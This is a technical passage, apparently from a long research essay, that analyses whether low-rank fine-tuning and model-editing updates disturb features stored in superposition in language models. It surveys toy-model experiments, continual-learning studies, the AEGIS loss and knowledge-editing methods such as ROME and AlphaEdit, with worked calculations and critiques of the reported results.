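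Leaks can also cancel the intended effect. Shi and colleagues describe three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an empty input. No reading method could detect that combination, and updating the matrix could not make it respond to it.

Real fine-tuning also changes more than one response. Suppose training gives ten features the same new output, so that ΔW = δv(f₁ + … + f₁₀)ᵀ. This update still has rank one, but its typical leak on an unrelated input is √10 times as large as with one feature, about 0.48. At δ = 1, the later feature along v would be falsely active on about one input in six.

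The energy identity extends this to any update. In a tight frame, with k features active at unit strength and random signs, the average squared size of the disturbance is

(k/d)‖ΔW‖²_F

The number of stored features cancels out. The same formula, with W₀ in place of ΔW, gives the size of the original output. The disturbance relative to the output is therefore ‖ΔW‖_F/‖W₀‖_F. An update with 1% of the norm of the original matrix changes the output on a typical unrelated input by about 1% of its length.

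Even a small low-rank update can make a large change along a few directions. The original output spreads over 4,096 directions, and a typical one carries 1/64 of its length. If a square matrix receives a rank-one update with 1% of its norm, the whole change falls along one direction, where it is about 64% as large as the output's normal variation. If the update instead has rank 8 and equal singular values, the change is about 23% as large as the normal variation along each of eight directions. Whether this matters depends on how later layers use those directions.

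Depth can reduce the leak relative to the intended effect. If 32 layers each receive an update that writes to the same direction, the intended effects add up to 32 times that of one layer. If the layers arrange their features independently, the leaks partly cancel and grow only by a factor of √32, so the leak falls from 15% of the intended effect to about 3%. If every layer uses the same arrangement, it stays at 15%. In both cases the absolute size of the leak grows, unless thresholds between the layers remove it. Shi and colleagues describe a network designed by Adler and Shavit that can chain operations to any depth without accumulating error, but it works only with at most two features active at once, and training need not find anything like it.

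### When the measurement matrix changes

An update also changes the direction that represents each feature in the layer's output. For feature i, the direction changes from W₀fᵢ to W₀fᵢ + ΔWfᵢ, but any later layer that the update leaves unchanged still reads the feature along W₀fᵢ.

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, analysed this situation for compressed sensing, where a signal passes through a matrix A but the person recovering it believes the matrix was A + E. They proved that basis pursuit remains stable. For an exactly sparse signal without other noise, the recovery error is at most a constant times the relative size of E.

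With δ₂ₖ = 0.1 and a perturbation of 5%, the constant is 9.06, compared with 5.53 for an unperturbed matrix. The bound then allows an error of about half the length of the measured vector. The error was much smaller in simulations. Herman and Strohmer generated random 128 by 512 matrices, perturbed them by 1%, 5% and 10%, and recovered signals with ten nonzero entries. The average errors were 0.97%, 4.9% and 9.7% of the signal's length, almost equal to the perturbations.

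If the features form a tight frame, the relative perturbation caused by a weight update is the largest singular value of ΔW divided by that of W₀. The result then suggests that damage from small updates grows in proportion to their size. The guarantee stops holding before the perturbation reaches 19%, and at a smaller perturbation if the features overlap more.

The analogy with a language model is loose because basis pursuit is a much better decoder than a neuron with a threshold, and a threshold can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. The simulations also used dense random perturbations. A low-rank update with the same largest singular value has a much smaller Frobenius norm, so its disturbance would be smaller on average but concentrated in a few directions.

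### Interference in trained networks

These calculations assume a geometry that nobody has verified in a language model. Experiments on trained networks can show whether interference between features affects a model's behaviour, but the three below did not measure the side effects of a weight update.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In toy networks with three times as many classes as dimensions, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict the most effective attack. The attacks an optimiser found closely matched these predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

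They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made one classifier mistake a truck for a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. For classes other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with ten classes in two dimensions, but only 0.16 in ten dimensions.

This is good evidence that the worst case is real and that an optimiser can find it. But the average overlap was 0.61 in the two-dimensional classifier and 0.12 in the ten-dimensional one, both far above the 0.016 expected from crowding in 4,096 dimensions. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also had similar directions, so some of the overlap was learned.

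Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for interference between apparently unrelated features in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They used SAEs to find pairs of features whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions overlapped. Activating one feature of a pair shifted the model's predictions towards words associated with the other, and larger overlaps produced larger shifts.

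Some of these effects carried over to larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, intervening on features that overlapped strongly with location features in the small models brought location words into the top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random features and 37.2% for the location features themselves. But overlapping features did no better than random ones for science words in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (20.4% against 20.2%), and they did worse for number words in GPT-2 Small (30.3% against 34.7%).

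The transfer between models is hard to explain by incidental overlap, because the pairs that overlap by chance should differ between separately trained models. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious relations in the pairs that recurred, and at least one model found a plausible relation in 27.7% of cases. They suggest that a link between Beethoven and frustration, which both models missed, may reflect how people write about his deafness. Many of the "unrelated" overlaps may therefore be learned. They are also large, at 0.3 or more in the transfer experiments, so we can infer little from them about thousands of overlaps of 0.016.

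Interference may also cause errors on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap predicts which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong. It summed the overlaps among only the features relevant to a given input, which is closer to how much an update would leak than the coherence of all features is. Models failed more often on two-step questions, and on facts in other languages, when the concepts involved had similar representations. This is a correlation, and such concepts may be hard to combine for other reasons, such as being easy to confuse in the training data.

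## Forgetting in toy models of superposition

The calculations so far treated the arrangement of features as fixed, but fine-tuning can also change it. The exact feature directions of a language model are unknown, but in a toy model the researcher chooses the features and can measure their directions before and after training.

### The original toy model

The pentagon comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Elhage and colleagues gave it a list a of N feature strengths as input. Each strength is nonzero with probability p, in which case it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d dimensions and reads it back along the same directions:

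h = Fa

a′ = ReLU(FᵀFa + b)

The columns of F are the feature vectors, whose lengths can now vary, and b is the bias. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(aᵢ − a′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of errors on feature i.

If features are sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. For a single feature at full strength and a bias of zero, the loss summed over features is

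L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖fᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(fᵢ · fⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first term is smallest when every feature has length one. The second penalises only positive overlap, because of the ReLU. If two features point in opposite directions, their overlap therefore adds nothing to the loss unless both are active.

Whether features share a direction depends on how sparse they are. Suppose two equally important features, each active with probability p, have one dimension between them. If the network stores one and outputs the average value of the other, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores them as an opposite pair, the loss is p²/3. Storing the pair gives about a nineteenth of the loss of dropping a feature at p = 0.05, but four times the loss at p = 1.

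In a toy model with five dimensions and 20 features of steadily declining importance, the less important features went into superposition first as sparsity increased, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

A feature's frequency also affects how it is stored, which is the result most relevant to fine-tuning. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature disappeared. A narrow fine-tuning dataset makes most features rarer and so might erase them, but the experiment didn't test this, because they trained a new network for each frequency instead of continuing to train an old one. They also found that gradient descent often fails to move from one arrangement to another, so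 a short fine-tuning run might leave the old arrangement in place even when a better one exists.

### When interference helps

The features above were independent. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the networks usually stored them in perpendicular directions. If there was no room for that, the networks placed them side by side, and with even less room, merged them into a single direction. With three pairs of features in two dimensions, no pair merged when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged by about 25%.

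Overlap between features that occur together can be useful. If two features are always active together at strength 1, a model can store both in the same direction, each as a vector of length 1/√2. The activation then has length √2, and each feature reads as exactly 1 without a ReLU, half from its own signal and half from the other's interference. The rule that a linear network can represent no more features than it has dimensions assumes that the features vary independently.

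In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for this constructive interference in a toy model trained on real text. Each input records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, appear in a chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The network is Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder, so the features are known, but their correlations come from language. With 200 dimensions, words with similar meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December", which helped reconstruct it.

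Weight decay has this effect because the helpful arrangement needs smaller weights. If every feature has length one and a ReLU filters the interference, the squared norm of F is about N, or 10,000 here. If the correlations are strong enough for d directions to capture all the variation, a squared norm of d, or 1,000, is enough. Real text meets that condition only approximately, so a network can use both methods, letting correlated features support one another and filtering the remaining interference.

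The learned overlap between December and Christmas thus produces leaks that add up instead of cancelling, so the typical leak of 0.15 in the running example does not apply to them. If an update meant for December also responds to Christmas, whether that counts as a disturbance depends on what the developer wanted. Treating overlaps as random may still be adequate for unrelated features, since these experiments don't show that such features overlap more than crowding requires.

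The benefit also lasts only while the two features stay correlated. If only one of the two features on the shared line is active, both read as 0.5, so the true signal is halved and a false one of equal size appears. Fine-tuning on financial reports, for example, would supply many examples that mention December but not Christmas.

### Training on one task after another

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence, measures forgetting directly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trace it to changes in individual feature vectors. Their measure is allocated capacity, which is the same quantity as the dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues:

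Cᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (fᵢ · fⱼ)², where the sum includes i itself.

A feature loses capacity if it rotates towards others, or if it shrinks while others still overlap with it, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Forgetting can also happen without a loss of capacity if unchanged later layers misread the feature, but retraining those layers can recover it.

Their toy model encodes the features as h = Fa, as before, but instead of reconstructing them it predicts a number, ŷ = w · h. The vector w, called a probe, belongs to the current task. Their formula for the average change in a feature vector during one step of gradient descent simplifies to

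Δfᵢ = −η × average of (ŷ − y)aᵢ × w

where η is the learning rate and y is the correct answer. Every feature vector moves along the probe direction, by an amount that depends on how its activity correlates with the prediction error. A feature that is never active in the new task doesn't move at all.

Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in sequence, with five probes for each. In one condition, every feature was active in every task but only some were relevant to each. In the other, each task used its own features. Forgetting was much worse in the first condition, where features both faded and overlapped more. It worsened further as the number of probes rose, because the probes left fewer directions unread. Forgetting therefore peaks when tasks share features but use them differently, which matches earlier findings that moderately similar tasks interfere more than very similar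 or very different ones.

The protection for inactive features is weak evidence about superposition in a real weight matrix. The toy encoder receives the features as separate inputs, one per column of F, so training can change one column without changing the others. A matrix inside a language model receives activations in which the features already overlap, so a gradient step on an activation h changes the response to every feature with fᵢ · h ≠ 0, whether or not that feature is active. This is the kind of disturbance described in the first premise, and the one-layer model excludes it by construction.

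When the encoder had more layers, some forgetting appeared even between tasks with no features in common, probably because the later layers received mixtures of features instead of separate ones. However, Masip and colleagues found little loss of capacity in this case. The feature vectors had grown longer, and the old probes decoded them inaccurately.

Weight decay also removes the protection because it shrinks the vectors of inactive features. This is a risk for full fine-tuning more than for LoRA, where weight decay normally shrinks the update instead of the original weights.

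Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five pairs of classes in sequence to see which kind of change dominates in a trained network. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a version of the SAE that finds features shared by several models. Accuracy on old classes fell although overlap barely changed. They then built new readouts from the current feature vectors, which should have restored accuracy if misreading were the only problem. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, so fading was the better explanation. Overlap was higher when the classifier had to choose among all the classes at once. The experiments are small, and the results are subject to the uncertainties of SAE features.

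### Whether more superposition means more forgetting

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in a toy model of superposition in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. A frozen random network turns 50 features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a second frozen network assigns one of 25 classes. A trainable encoder then compresses the signal to nine dimensions in one variant and five in another. Each task uses different features, and training replays some examples from earlier tasks.

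They measured a feature's strength as the length of the encoder's response to that feature alone, and its superposition as the sum of the squared projections of all other features onto its direction. They defined retention as the rate at which the feature's strength changes. They then searched for a sparse polynomial that predicts retention from strength, superposition and the time since the feature first appeared.

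Sparser features overlapped more, as in the original toy model. Superposition dipped at the start of each new task and then grew again. Features lost the most strength when they were both weak and heavily overlapped. For strong features, more overlap made little difference to forgetting and sometimes went with slightly less of it.

Two details of the method weaken this result. The polynomial can have terms up to degree ten, which allows 286 possible terms in three variables. Wasilewski and colleagues report that the selected terms varied between runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. Their measure of superposition also depends on the length of the feature vectors. Two features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a superposition of 0.25 and an allocated capacity of 0.8. If both double in length, the superposition rises to 1 while the capacity stays at 0.8. Part of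 the reported growth in superposition may therefore reflect longer vectors.

Retention is also only a proxy for forgetting, because a feature can keep its length while rotating away from the direction that later layers read. Wasilewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect retention to accuracy. Still, Masip and colleagues' image classifier supports the same answer, since it forgot without any large increase in overlap.

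### A theory of merging directions

Neither continual-learning study imitates the narrow datasets behind the worry about fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues make them the centre of their theory. They begin with the loss of the toy autoencoder and sort it by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ᴺL₀ + Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹L₁ + [N(N − 1)/2]p²(1 − p)ᴺ⁻²L₂ + …

Here Lₖ is the average loss when exactly k features are active. During pretraining p is tiny, so L₁ is the most important term that depends on the features, and it favours nearly perpendicular directions. Narrow data raises p for the task's features. For the pentagon's five features, raising p from 5% to 50% increases the share of inputs with two or more active features from 2% to 81%.

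Features that are always active together interfere constantly. Training could remove this interference by making them perpendicular, or by merging them into one direction along their sum. Chen and colleagues argue that merging works better when dimensions are scarce, because it frees a direction and reduces interference with all other features. Merging loses almost nothing on the narrow data, since the features never appear separately there.

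On general text, the merged features appear separately. If ten perpendicular features have merged and only one is active, the network reads all ten at a tenth of that feature's strength. The false readings of the nine inactive features push the activation towards tokens associated with the task, and a large enough push changes the prediction.

The merging step is the weakest part of this account. The benefit of merging two features is

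Σ λ꜀(f꜀ · v)²

where v is the direction that merging frees and λ꜀ is the importance of another feature c multiplied by its frequency. On narrow data most other features are almost never active, so λ꜀ is close to zero and the benefit nearly vanishes. The task's own features remain frequent, but a few hundred of them would fit into 4,096 dimensions without any overlap. The experiments of Elhage and colleagues also found that correlated features become perpendicular where they can. Weight decay might cause merging anyway, for the reason that Prieto and colleagues give. The loss itself is another problem: it belongs to a network that must reconstruct every feature, whereas fine-tuning only trains a language model to predict the next token.

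The theory also relies on the idealised weight matrix mentioned earlier, with one row per feature. Chen and colleagues call it virtual and prove that such a matrix always exists. If the features span the space, any square matrix M satisfies

M = [M(FFᵀ)⁻¹F]Fᵀ

and the rows of Fᵀ are the feature directions. The algebra is correct, but it holds for every M, including a random one, so it provides no evidence about how training organises a layer. The pentagon makes this plain. There FFᵀ is 5/2 times the identity, so the two-by-two identity matrix equals (2/5)FFᵀ. A matrix of four numbers that treats every direction alike now has five "dedicated" rows containing ten numbers.

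An update to M also does not have to rotate these rows. They describe the features arriving at the layer, so if the earlier layers are unchanged, the rows can stay fixed and the whole change can go into the bracket. Rotating a single virtual row while holding the bracket fixed produces a rank-one change to M that also affects other features, as in the earlier calculations.

### The AEGIS experiments

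Chen and colleagues derived AEGIS, an extra term in the training loss, from this theory. Before fine-tuning, they run the original model on a broad set of examples and record the margin by which the correct token leads each other token. During fine-tuning, they train on the broad set as well as the target task. The extra term penalises the model if any of those margins changes by more than a tolerance or if another token overtakes the correct one.

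AEGIS was compared with ordinary full fine-tuning on the same mixture of target and broad data. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary loss | GSM8K, AEGIS | General accuracy, ordinary loss | General accuracy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 73.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
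| Gemma-2-9B | 75.5% | 80.1% | 55.3% | 58.4% |

Across three models and 14 tasks, AEGIS improved general accuracy in all 42 cases, by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but required about 1.3 times as much computation. Chen and colleagues report only that the variance across five runs stayed below 0.03. If this means a standard deviation of up to three points, that upper limit is larger than the gain in 36 of the 42 cases, though chance alone is unlikely to have produced a gain in every case.

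These results don't establish the theory, though AEGIS may well be a useful method. The experiments never measured feature directions, so they cannot show that any features merged. AEGIS penalises changes in the output whatever their cause, so it would help just as much if the damage had nothing to do with superposition.

The errors suggest a simpler cause. A model that has become too ready to produce the answers it was trained on would make the same mistakes without any merging of features. After ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B on a yes-or-no task, "yes" and "no" overtook the correct end-of-text token 10,457 times on general inputs. After training on mathematics or code, many of the most common errors favoured digits.

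Chen and colleagues also counted how often fine-tuning let a wrong token overtake a correct one. AEGIS reduced these new crossings by 24% to 33% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. AEGIS directly penalizes such crossings, so the reduction mainly shows that the penalty works. The totals are hard to reconcile. For GSM8K, the original model had 18.57 million crossings. Ordinary fine-tuning added 2.32 million and removed 5.75 million, which should leave 15.14 million, but the reported total is 4.37 million. The counts may cover different sets of tokens.

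### Rank as the missing variable

None of the toy experiments restricts the rank of an update. Elhage and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while the two continual-learning studies allowed training to change the whole encoder. Chen and colleagues included LoRA in a supplementary experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the share of trainable parameters. AEGIS outperformed the ordinary loss at equal shares, on both GSM8K and the general benchmarks. But this result compares two losses, so it does not show whether a lower rank disturbs more features.

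The closest substitute is the number of probes in Masip and colleagues' model. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes F by a matrix whose rank is at most the number of probes, and more probes produced more forgetting. This is only weak evidence that low rank is safer, because adding probes also changes the task. Masip and colleagues also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately and so removes the limit on rank.

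A decisive experiment would start with a trained toy network in which a matrix W₀ receives features already in superposition. It would freeze W₀, add a LoRA update, and train the network to respond differently to a few features. The main variable would be the rank of the update, from one to full rank. The experiment would also have to vary the number of features per dimension, the number active at once, and whether the target features overlap with others by chance or because they occur together.

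Each comparison should be run twice, once with the norm of the update held constant and once with performance on the new task held constant. If the features are evenly spread, fixing the norm should make the total disturbance about the same at every rank, so rank could matter only through how the disturbance is distributed and how much of it passes the thresholds. Fixing performance would show whether low-rank training needs a larger update to learn the same thing.

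The crucial control is a network that has no more features than dimensions and represents them in perpendicular directions. If this network forgot as much as one with superposition, superposition would not be the cause. If forgetting increased with the number of features per dimension but not as the rank of the update fell, it would depend on superposition, not on low rank.

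## Whether an update can be built to spare other features

The third premise is that training does not avoid disturbing unrelated features. Little in ordinary training prevents this, since each gradient step in full fine-tuning changes the response to every feature that overlaps with the current activation. A less harmful update might still exist, and model-editing researchers have looked for one because they want to change one fact without affecting the rest.

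### The least disruptive edit

ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. It treats one weight matrix as a lookup table that takes a key k, an activation encoding the subject, and returns a value v, which carries the associated fact. The edited matrix must return a new value v* for the edited subject's key k*. Many updates would achieve this, and ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for other inputs least on average.

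Let e = v* − Wk* be the required change in output, and let C be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, called the second-moment matrix. The average squared change in output is

average of ‖ΔWk‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

Minimising this subject to ΔWk* = e gives ΔW C = λk*ᵀ for some vector λ, so ΔW = λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes λ, and the result is

ΔW = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula by treating W as the best fit to the facts it already stores.

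The best edit has rank one, like the smallest update that changes one feature, even though the minimisation allowed any rank. This counts against the fifth premise, at least for a single edit. A batch of edits needs a rank of at most the number of facts in it.

A two-dimensional example shows what C⁻¹ does. Suppose ordinary keys have an average squared size of 9 along a common direction and 1 along a rare one, and the edit is for k* = (1, 1). The table compares ROME with the smallest update that makes the same edit, assuming e has length one.

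| Update | Response to common direction | Response to rare direction | Average squared change | Squared norm of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Smallest norm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

ROME moves the damage onto rare inputs, which reduces the average damage by 64%. But it also needs a larger update, so in a tight frame the energy identity implies that the total disturbance, counting rare and common features equally, rises by 64%.

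If C is proportional to the identity, C⁻¹ cancels and ROME's formula gives the smallest-norm update. This happens when the features are evenly spread, equally common and independent, with random signs. Activations then have the same mean square in every direction, so the update can't disturb other features less by favoring some directions over others.

### Interference between edited facts

Edits accumulate. Hu, Cao and colleagues show that after n ROME edits, the output for an unrelated key kⱼ has changed by

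Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)eᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

The coefficient p is the leak from the compressed-sensing calculations, with C⁻¹ inserted. It measures how much two keys overlap after whitening, a rescaling that makes ordinary text vary equally in every direction. If p is zero for every pair of keys, the edits do not interfere.

To measure p, Hu, Cao and colleagues took 128 facts that all their models could complete, recorded each key at the last token of the subject, and estimated C from Wikipedia. They did this at every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Every layer had nonzero coefficients between different facts. Most were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Within a model family, the distribution of coefficients tended to peak more sharply at zero as model size increased.

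They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails, but the measurement cannot establish this. Even GPT-2 Small has 3,072 dimensions at this point in the network, more than enough for 128 perpendicular keys. Two keys can overlap because they share features, and even randomly chosen keys would rarely be exactly perpendicular.

A shared last token explains the largest coefficients more simply than related knowledge, the explanation Hu, Cao and colleagues give. GPT-J computes its first-layer key from the last token alone, so subjects that end in the same token have identical keys. In that layer, p was 1.00 between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The next pair on the list, at 0.13, is Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, an operating system and a car whose names both end in "2000".

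When Hu, Cao and colleagues applied one ROME edit after another to GPT-J, its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it no longer recalled them. The researchers expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but that requires the leaks to point the same way. With a typical p of 0.01, a thousand edits of equal size would produce a combined leak about 0.3 times the size of one edit if the leaks had random directions, and ten times the size if they were aligned. The experiment did not compare models with more and less overlap, so it does not show how much of the damage came from overlap.

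### The price of exact protection

ROME only reduces the average change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to eliminate it for stored knowledge. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions perpendicular to all of them, which form the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update. Since PK₀ = 0, the edited matrix returns exactly the old value for every stored key:

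(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀

If the stored keys span the space, however, P is zero and no edit is possible. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that this is usually the case. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are rarely exactly zero, so they count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The total squared change to the stored outputs can then reach 0.01 times the squared norm of the update, which is small for one edit but grows as edits add up. Like ROME, the method puts the damage in the directions where stored inputs vary least, but it uses a hard cutoff instead of a gradual weighting.

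An update can exactly protect a smaller set of features, but it must be larger to do so. Suppose an update must change feature 1 by δ and leave m other features untouched. It can respond only to the part of f₁ perpendicular to all m of their directions. If those directions are random, that part has a squared length of about 1 − m/d, so the squared norm of the smallest suitable update rises from δ² to δ²/(1 − m/d). The table applies this to the running example of 65,536 evenly spread features in 4,096 dimensions.

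| Features protected exactly | Total squared disturbance of the rest | Typical change to each unprotected feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15δ² | 0.015δ |
| 2,048 | 31δ² | 0.022δ |
| 4,000 | about 680δ² | 0.11δ |
| 4,095 | about 65,500δ² | about δ |

Protecting 2,048 features only doubles the total. Protecting 4,095, the most that the counting argument allows, changes each of the other 61,440 about as much as the target. Minimizing the number of changed features is therefore a poor goal for an update, because reaching the minimum badly damages the unprotected features.

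### How well null-space editing works

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. After 98.9% of the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. The model edited with AlphaEdit also kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, whereas models edited with earlier methods had lost most of theirs by 2,000.

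AlphaEdit did not leave other knowledge unchanged, since specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The neighbouring prompts used to measure specificity concern similar subjects and the same kind of fact, so this damage may come from learned overlap.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced these editing scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. The researchers could not determine whether the editing or the released code was responsible. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose architectures differ from the one it was designed for.

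At 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48–49% in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested, about what guessing between two answers would give. At 10,000 edits, it was back to 98% in GPT-J. They leave open whether this recovery is real. For GPT-J, an error in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than a real drop and recovery, because *BetaEdit* reports 95.9% at 5,000 edits on a stricter measure. For Llama-3-8B, the decline looks real. *BetaEdit* reports zero efficacy after 5,000 edits made one at a time, and Suresh and Hariharan found that the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

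Liu, Liu and Li attribute the failure to leakage. AlphaEdit's change to the stored outputs kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. Their method restores a penalty on that change and adds earlier edits to the protected set. On Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was still 73.2% after 10,000 edits, but specificity, on their stricter measure, had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

The projection also depends on which keys the developer collects, because a finite sample gives only an approximate null space, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out. *EvoEdit* (2025) addresses a related problem by updating the projection after each edit so that it also covers the new facts.

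In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) question whether the projection matters at all. In the layer of Llama-3-8B they examined, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so the projection matrix P was almost the identity. Disabling it barely changed the results. The strength of the penalty on the update's norm mattered far more. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy, because the protected directions also carried information the edits needed.

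Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the projection to three other editing methods improved their editing scores by 28% on average. Those methods control the size of their updates differently, which may explain the discrepancy. For AlphaEdit, the *FisherEdit* result fits the energy identity, where total disturbance depends on the norm of the update.

### Protecting important weights during LoRA training

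A developer can also protect behaviour by limiting changes to the weights it depends on most. *FisherEdit* estimates each weight's importance from the Fisher information, here the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and penalises changes to important weights more. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity was modestly higher than with a uniform penalty (75.7% against 72.2%), and efficacy was 99.9% in both cases.

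LaLoRA applies this idea to LoRA. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate the importance of each adapter weight before training, using a few examples from three commonsense reasoning tests that stand in for the pretraining data. During fine-tuning, they add the penalty

λ Σ Dᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is an adapter weight, θᵢ⁰ its starting value, Dᵢ its importance and λ the strength of the penalty.

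The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured forgetting on the three commonsense tests. The table gives averages over three runs. The $L^2$ penalty treats all adapter weights as equally important, and MIGU updates only weights associated with large outputs.

| Method | Commonsense accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, tuned to retain | 64.9% | 24.0% |
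| LaLoRA, tuned to learn | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| $L^2$ penalty, tuned to retain | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| $L^2$ penalty, tuned to learn | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| MIGU, tuned to retain | 63.8% | 25.3% |

LaLoRA retained 4.0 points more than ordinary LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower on the new task, a difference within the variation between runs. But the plain $L^2$ penalty retained 2.4 points more than ordinary LoRA without lowering the new-task score, so much of the benefit came from keeping the adapter close to its starting point. The importance estimates added perhaps 1.6 points, and MIGU did about as well as the version of LaLoRA tuned to favor learning the new task. Sliwa and colleagues find a clearer advantage for LaLoRA across the full range of penalty strengths.

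LoRA starts with B at zero, and the gradient with respect to A passes through B, so it is also zero. LaLoRA therefore estimates an importance of zero for every weight in A, and its penalty falls entirely on B, even though the rows of A determine which features the update responds to. LaLoRA can limit how strongly the adapter writes to sensitive outputs, but it does not directly stop A from turning towards features that the model needs elsewhere.

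Restricting an update's outputs to directions that no later step reads also has limits. Such directions are probably scarce in a language model, because thousands of neurons read each layer. They were scarce in the toy model of Masip and colleagues when it had many probes.

### Damage to neighbouring skills

Protection based on general text may also miss the tasks closest to the new one. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a published direct edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a rank-one LoRA adapter. The targets were two spatial reasoning tasks, one about an observer's viewpoint and one, StepGame, about chains of relative positions. The paper measured side effects on two distance-comparison tasks that neither method trained on.

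| Model | Viewpoint task | StepGame | Distance on a map | Distance between products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 22.1% | 33.7% | 94% | 92% |
| Rank-one LoRA | 100% | 98.8% | 0–2% | 0–2% |

The experiment shows that an unconstrained rank-one update can wipe out neighbouring skills. It is not a fair test of whether direct edits spare more features, because LoRA learned far more. The direct edit mostly stopped the model from reasoning in endless loops, whereas LoRA taught the model a new procedure.

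The errors suggest that learned overlap is the cause. The LoRA-trained models answered distance questions with the solution template for StepGame, so they seem to have treated similar questions as instances of the task they had learned. Random interference from thousands of unrelated features would be unlikely to produce such a systematic mistake.

### What "necessarily" can mean

ROME's derivation does not require C to describe ordinary text. A developer could instead give every feature j a weight wⱼ for how important it is to leave alone, and use C = Σ wⱼfⱼfⱼᵀ, with the sum running over every feature except the target. The same algebra shows that any update with ΔWf₁ = e satisfies

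Σ wⱼ‖ΔWfⱼ‖² ≥ ‖e‖² / (f₁ᵀC⁻¹f₁)

If the features with positive weight span the space, the right-hand side is greater than zero, so some disturbance is unavoidable at any rank. With equal weights and a tight frame, the formula gives 15δ² in the running example, as before. Changing the weights moves the disturbance to different features. A rank-one update can always reach the minimum.

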